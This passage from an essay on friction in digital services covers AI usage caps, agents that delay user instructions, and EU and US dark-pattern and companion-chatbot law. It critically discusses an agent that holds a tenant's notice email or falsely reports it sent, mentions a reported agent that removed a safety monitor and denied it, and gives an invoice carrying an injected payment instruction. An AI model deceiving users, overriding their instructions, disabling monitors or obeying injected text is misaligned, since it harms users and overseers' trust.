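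Such a cap is not coercive in itself. A company may decide how much it sells for a monthly fee, and a subscriber who uses up the allowance is no worse off than the contract specified. But if the company sells a generous allowance, halves it in the middle of a paid year, and then offers to restore it for an extra fee, that proposal is a threat relative to what the subscriber was promised, much like the offer to spare the photos of users who watch an advertisement.

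Presenting a cost limit as concern for the user is dishonest. An assistant can say "You've used today's allowance, and it resets at six", which is true and lets people plan. "Time for a rest!" is misleading if paying would let the user continue. It clearly fails the publicity test, since few users would still feel cared for once they learned that the advice depends on their plan.

A usage limit set for mixed motives can still benefit users. Someone whose allowance runs out at midnight may sleep better for it, which is a benefit if we judge the limit by its effects. But nobody designed the cap to produce that benefit or to avoid harm, and the benefit will disappear when computing gets cheaper or the user upgrades. If a user reaches the cap while talking about suicide, the company should let the conversation continue. The extra messages would use very little computing, and anyone setting a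 limit for the user's sake would have included that exception from the start.

Break prompts may also serve the provider's interests rather than the user's. A provider that charges a flat fee saves money whenever a heavy user takes its advice to log off, so it has a reason to send prompts to the users who cost it the most instead of those who are most unhappy. Outsiders could check this if the provider published what triggers a prompt.

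### An agent that waits

A tenant has a row with a neighbour and, at twenty to midnight, tells an AI agent to email the landlord and give notice on the flat. The agent has access to a year of messages in which the tenant praises the flat, and it predicts that they will regret giving notice. It could send the email, ask first, refuse, or hold the email until morning.

Delaying a user's instruction can have side effects, just as carrying it out can. Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to send notice to their landlord late on the last day of the month, and the agent holds the message until morning. If the tenancy runs by the calendar month, the tenant may owe another month's rent, say £900, even though they may have meant every word. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects in the October revision, and that guidance seems to apply naturally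 to delays. An agent rarely knows enough about its user's affairs to be sure that a delay is harmless.

Asking is better in almost every way. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its model to check with the person when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. The agent could write, "Shall I send this now, or keep it until eight?" Asking takes seconds, and the tenant's answer is better evidence than the agent's forecast, because the tenant knows about the rent and the agent may not. If the tenant says "now", the agent should send the email without asking again.

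An open refusal would be too strong here, but a tenant who reads "I won't send this" can still send the email from their own mailbox by 11:55. If the assistant holds the email in a queue instead, the tenant may believe that the matter is being dealt with.

In the worst version, the agent holds the email and says nothing, or reports that it was sent. Even if the agent meant well and the tenant was relieved the next morning, it would have deceived them about their own situation. They would be making other decisions that night, such as looking for a new flat, in the belief that the email had been sent. Users also can't rely on an agent to admit what it did. Constantin mentions that OpenAI had recently reported on an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The record of what an agent did, and when, should therefore come from a system that the agent can't edit, as an ordinary outbox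 does for email.

Some delays respect the user's authority. Users can arrange a delay themselves, for example by telling the agent to hold angry emails until morning. An agent can also delay to check that an instruction came from the user. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, and an agent that reads its user's mail will encounter messages written to exploit it. If an invoice contains a line telling the agent to pay £4,000 into a new account, the agent should hold the payment and ask the user, who can confirm or refuse in one word. The wait could be inconvenient if the invoice is genuine, but the agent is only checking that the user authorised the payment, not judging whether it is wise.

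## What the law forbids and what it requires

Laws on friction pull in two directions. Some forbid companies to put obstacles in front of people who want to leave, refuse or complain. Others require companies to interrupt people who would rather carry on, or to check their age before letting them in. These are the main rules in the EU and the United States:

| Rule | Effect on friction | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
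|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Removes it | Users of online platforms | Applies since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | Anyone affected by an AI system | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Mostly removes it | Consumers in the EU | Proposal |
| US "click-to-cancel" rule | Would have removed it | Subscribers | Struck down in July 2025 |
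| California privacy regulations | Remove it in one direction, add it in the other | Californians whose data companies sell or share | In force |
| California AB 1609 | Removes it | Customers of large companies | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Adds it | Users of companion chatbots, mainly minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Adds it | All users of AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 |
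| New York S9051B | Adds it | Minors, and adults through age checks | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's existing bans

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The European Commission may issue guidelines on three practices in particular: making one choice more prominent, asking again after the user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the site sold blue ticks that users could mistake for proof of identity.

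Article 25's ban has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant isn't spread to the public, so the ban probably doesn't cover it, though it may cover an app where users publish characters for others to talk to. The ban also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so it excludes most purchases and subscriptions.

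The AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a platform. Its ban on manipulation has four conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
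- **Causation.** The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion's reply to a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" could well count as a manipulative technique. A provider can't escape merely by denying that it meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough, although the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative. The plea has an effect, since some users stay who would have left. But in the experiments on such replies, people typically stayed for another minute or so, which would not count as significant harm. A case would need a user whose sleep or work had suffered badly. This is possible because the Act's preamble says that harm may build up over time, but a regulator would have to show that the pleading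 caused it.

Under the same conditions, an AI companion that feigns sadness to get its user to go to bed is almost certainly legal, because sleeping does no harm. The Act's prohibition therefore does not cover a good deal of manipulation, including some that is wrong.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general consumer law since 2005, forbids traders to coerce consumers. One factor in judging a case is whether the trader threatened to do something it could not legally do. The directive covers only conduct connected with selling, so it would apply to "Renew your subscription or I tell your spouse you drink" but mostly not to "Stop drinking or I tell your spouse." For the second threat, the user would have to rely on privacy law or criminal law.

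### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the attention economy, digital subscriptions and in-app purchases. Parliament and the national governments still have to negotiate the text. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force. A timetable published alongside comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, a German collection of expert comments, has it fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

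The proposal would close the first gap in Article 25. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the proposal's ban on deceptive and manipulative design would bind every trader with an online interface, whether or not the trader is a platform. An annex would also list designs that are banned in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. A companion proposal on enforcement would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, as Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*.

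The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act's most important change for AI companions may be its definition of "transactional decisions", which consumer law protects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal explicitly includes decisions to continue using a service. Regulators could then act against a chatbot that manipulates people into staying, even if they never spend anything, and without having to prove significant harm.

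According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal would also require companies that sell subscriptions to let people cancel online in a few clicks, remind them of renewals and let them reach a human. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the user expressly agreed when it ended. This adds friction before payment, so a user who forgot about a trial would no longer be charged, as usually happens now. Busch likes the rule but warns that it covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro.

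Busch also welcomes new rules meant to keep consumers in control of what AI shopping agents buy. An agent that asks before paying would presumably fit these rules better than one that delays orders on its own initiative.

### The long way out of Amazon Prime

American federal law has no general ban on dark patterns, but the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 sets rules for companies that sell subscriptions online. They must explain the terms before taking payment details, obtain informed consent, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the act.

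In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership scheme. People could join with a click or two, sometimes without realising it. To leave, the agency alleged, they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. In September 2025, days after the trial opened, Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, using the same method as signing up.

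The case resembles that of the subscriber who must click through six screens, and it shows that such designs can be illegal even without a specific rule on screens. But it took more than two years of litigation to establish what "simple" meant for one company. The FTC had tried to set a standard for all companies in October 2024, when it adopted the "click-to-cancel" rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The court found that the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis, which it must publish for any rule with an annual effect of more than $100 million.

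The FTC reopened the subject in early 2026 by asking for comments on a new rule. Meanwhile it has kept suing under the 2010 statute. In its 2025 complaint against Uber, the FTC alleges that cancelling a subscription could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions.

### As easy to refuse as to agree

The click-to-cancel rule rested on a principle that privacy law had adopted earlier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means that the path to a more protective option may not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. A banner that offers "Accept all" beside "More information" fails, because a user can accept in one step but needs at least two to refuse. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500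 for several violations, including a cookie tool that took two steps to refuse and one to accept.

"Symmetry" is a slightly misleading name, because the rule only stops companies from making it harder to refuse to share data than to agree. They may make agreeing harder, and sometimes they must. If a Californian has told a company not to sell their data and later changes their mind, the regulations require a request and then a separate confirmation. Gambling limits that people can lower at once but raise only after a wait have the same structure. A truly symmetrical rule would weaken such limits by making them as easy to remove as to set.

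An equal-ease rule also protects subscribers less than it seems to. Consider again the present-biased subscriber who saves 10 by cancelling today or 8 by cancelling next month, at an effort of 1 per screen. If cancelling takes n screens, doing it today feels worth 5 − n and doing it next month feels worth (8 − n) / 2, so the subscriber cancels today only if n is less than 2. A service with three screens for joining and three for leaving would satisfy the rule, yet this subscriber would value cancelling at 2 today and 2.5 next month, and would put it off. A low fixed limit on steps would protect them better than a comparison with the sign-up process, which a company can lengthen.

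California's AB 1609 will also require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to connect a customer who is dealing with a machine to a person, or book a call back, within 15 minutes, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). This gives someone trying to cancel a way past a chatbot that keeps making new offers. But 15 minutes is generous, and a company could still make people wait for a call to do something a button could do in a second.

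### Reminders every three hours

The laws that add friction mostly concern companion chatbots. California's SB 243 covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and video game characters that talk only about their game. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide, including referring users to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

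New York's companion law protects adults as well. The operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. The notice need not suggest a break. However, the law defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks how its user is feeling may not be covered.

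Suppose someone talks to an AI companion from nine in the evening until two in the morning. In New York, this user sees a notice at nine and another at midnight, neither of which mentions sleep. An adult in California may see nothing if it is obvious that the app is a machine. A 15-year-old in California sees one suggestion to take a break, at midnight, if the operator knows their age. A user who logs off each night after two hours and fifty minutes never reaches the three-hour notice in either state. Nobody has shown that such notices shorten conversations, but they impose very little on people who ignore them.

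The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from obstructing users who want to leave, and it may also require the largest platforms to slow down users who stay. These platforms must reduce the risks their services create. In preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission objected that the app's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and introduced too little friction. It suggested effective breaks, including at night.

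### New York's rules for minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much more demanding law on 28 October 2026. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids operators to provide twelve "unsafe" features to minors. They include:

- claiming to be human or to have emotions,
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user,
- personal opinions and emotional appeals,
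- flattery,
- unprompted questions about the user's feelings,
- personal information learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session,
- encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help,
- content that promotes self-harm, and sexually explicit content.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers nearly any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics.

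The case for the law is that some teenagers have come to serious harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, says supporters wrote the bill with the attorney general.

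The list would stop a companion from pleading with a 15-year-old to stay. It would also ban emotional appeals such as "It makes me sad to see you awake", which few people will miss. But it would stop some of the most useful interventions too. "Yesterday you said you wanted to be asleep by twelve" seems to be illegal because it uses something personal from an earlier session, even though it is true, relevant and in the user's own words. Asking a teenager who has gone quiet whether they are all right also seems to be illegal, unless they raised the subject. The chatbot could still say "It's two o'clock", but people find that kind of message easiest to ignore. The legislature presumably wanted to stop companies from using intimate details to keep children talking. An exception for reminders that the user has asked for would have kept that protection and blocked fewer useful interventions.

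The flattery clause is also very broad. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final version dropped this condition, and it is unclear whether a tutor may tell a pupil "That's a smart question".

The law affects adults too, because an operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Yet it defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be one, which suggests that an operator who never asks is safe. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from New York's employers' association on an earlier version, called these two standards contradictory. They can work together, but only if operators check everyone who wants the features.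 Until detailed regulations exist, an operator may accept a user's word that they are a child but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that avoids government identity documents or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator, and it must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

### Could a dark-pattern ban catch a helpful delay?

A ban on designs that distort people's choices could in principle also prohibit a delay meant to help them. For example, a shopping agent might hold a late-night order for ten minutes, explain why, and offer a button to skip the wait. Because this delay affects a purchase, it currently falls mainly under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

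Outside its specific bans, the directive forbids a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Deciding not to buy counts as a decision, so the hold meets the second half of this definition whenever it works, even if the provider meant well.

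If the ten-minute hold is lawful, it is because the honest explanation leaves the user no less informed and the button leaves them in control. The legal position changes if the agent invents a reason for the hold, such as a security check by the bank, or lets the price rise during the wait without warning. It would also be hard to show professional diligence if the agent spent the ten minutes promoting a rival product for a commission.

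The proposed Digital Fairness Act could be harder on well-meant delays because its blacklist, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A single hold isn't a repeated attempt, but an agent that holds an order for a coat, asks whether the user still wants it and then asks again at checkout may be making one. Since the list applies in all circumstances, the agent's provider could not defend itself by showing that most users were grateful. This strictness seems right for an agent acting on its own guess, but it would be a mistake for hurdles that users set up themselves, such as a spending limit that asks for a second confirmation the next day. Legislators could avoid that mistake by exempting such hurdles.

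A companion app might wait 24 hours before closing an account because people who cancel at 2 a.m. sometimes regret it. This delay is much more likely to be found unlawful. The directive treats "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. A day's wait may not be onerous in itself, but it is if a renewal payment falls within it. An American regulator would ask whether the cancellation mechanism is simple, and one that makes people come back the next day to confirm is not. If the app also sends messages during the wait asking the user to reconsider, the practice resembles what the European blacklist is meant to forbid.

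The provider is right that a user who closes the account in anger may lose two years of conversations for good. To prevent this, the app can stop charging at once but keep the conversations recoverable for, say, 30 days, unless the user asks for them to be deleted immediately. This protects the user from regret without holding them to a contract they want to end. California's subscription law offers a model for warning users about what they will lose. A company may give this warning to people cancelling online, or offer them a discount, as long as a prominent "click to cancel" button stays on the same screen.

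### Is mandated friction a restriction on speech?

In the United States, the strongest legal objection to mandated friction comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that makes a company show a notice forces the company to speak, and a law that delays messages or restricts what a chatbot may say interferes with communication. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The state must then show that the law uses the least restrictive means to serve a compelling interest, which it generally fails to do.

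Frischmann and Benesch think this threat keeps people from even proposing good rules. They compare it to *Lochner v. New York*, a notorious 1905 case in which the Supreme Court used freedom of contract to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. They reply that much mandated friction regulates when and how people communicate, regardless of what they say. Courts have long accepted such rules offline, including bans on megaphones late at night and permit requirements for marches. These "time, place, and manner" restrictions face only intermediate scrutiny, which roughly requires a significant state interest, a rule that fits it reasonably closely, and ample other ways for people to communicate.

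The argument works well for a rule that every social media app must pause for six seconds before opening, since the pause is the same whatever the user is about to read. It doesn't support rules that depend on what a message says, as Frischmann and Benesch accept. They also concede that two of their own examples would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. The argument fits New York's list for minors poorly, because an operator can't tell whether a sentence is flattery or an opinion without looking at its content.

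Reminders fall in between. Courts are more lenient towards required statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and "You are not communicating with a human" is plainly factual. Requiring companies to give advice is riskier. Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to show young users messages about how social media affects their health, after an hour's use in a day or late at night. A federal judge temporarily blocked it in November 2025 as compelled speech. California's suggestion to take a break is milder, but it is also advice.

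Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against Character.AI over a boy's suicide, declined to treat it as speech at that early stage. Age-check laws now have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than they once did. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before visiting pornographic websites, and applied only intermediate scrutiny. But that decision concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, which is very different from a chatbot remembering that a user had a bad day.

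### Too weak or too meddling

Some critics think mandated controls do too little. Under the Digital Fairness Act, companies would have to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings, frustrated users and eventually a campaign to weaken the law. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience.

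The evidence from phones supports her doubts about the switch. Even users of the app one sec, who had gone looking for help, mostly kept its default wait, and people who haven't looked for help will seldom go through a settings menu. It is less clear that everything should start switched off. She cites a consultation in which 58 per cent of respondents favoured letting people opt in, but that figure includes only those who already wanted the EU to act. A better compromise might be to make people choose once, on a screen with two equally large buttons, and ask again only if they request it.

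Others object that the rules interfere too much. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology industry association, argues that New York's bill is vague, would discourage beneficial AI for young people, and should cover only children under 13. The Business Council added that pupils from poorer families, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew it. Both groups represent businesses that the law will burden, but the point about tutors is fair, because an AI tutor is less useful if it can't remember what upset a pupil last week, and richer families can pay for a human tutor who does.

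The charge of paternalism has less force against this law than it first seems to. Even Mill excluded minors from his principle, and an adult who has to prove their age bears a burden for the sake of children, as a careful driver does at a speed bump. But operators might not build the age checks. If it is cheaper to remove the features for everyone in New York, a 70-year-old widower who likes his AI companion to ask about his day will lose that, and he won't be able to get it back by proving his age.
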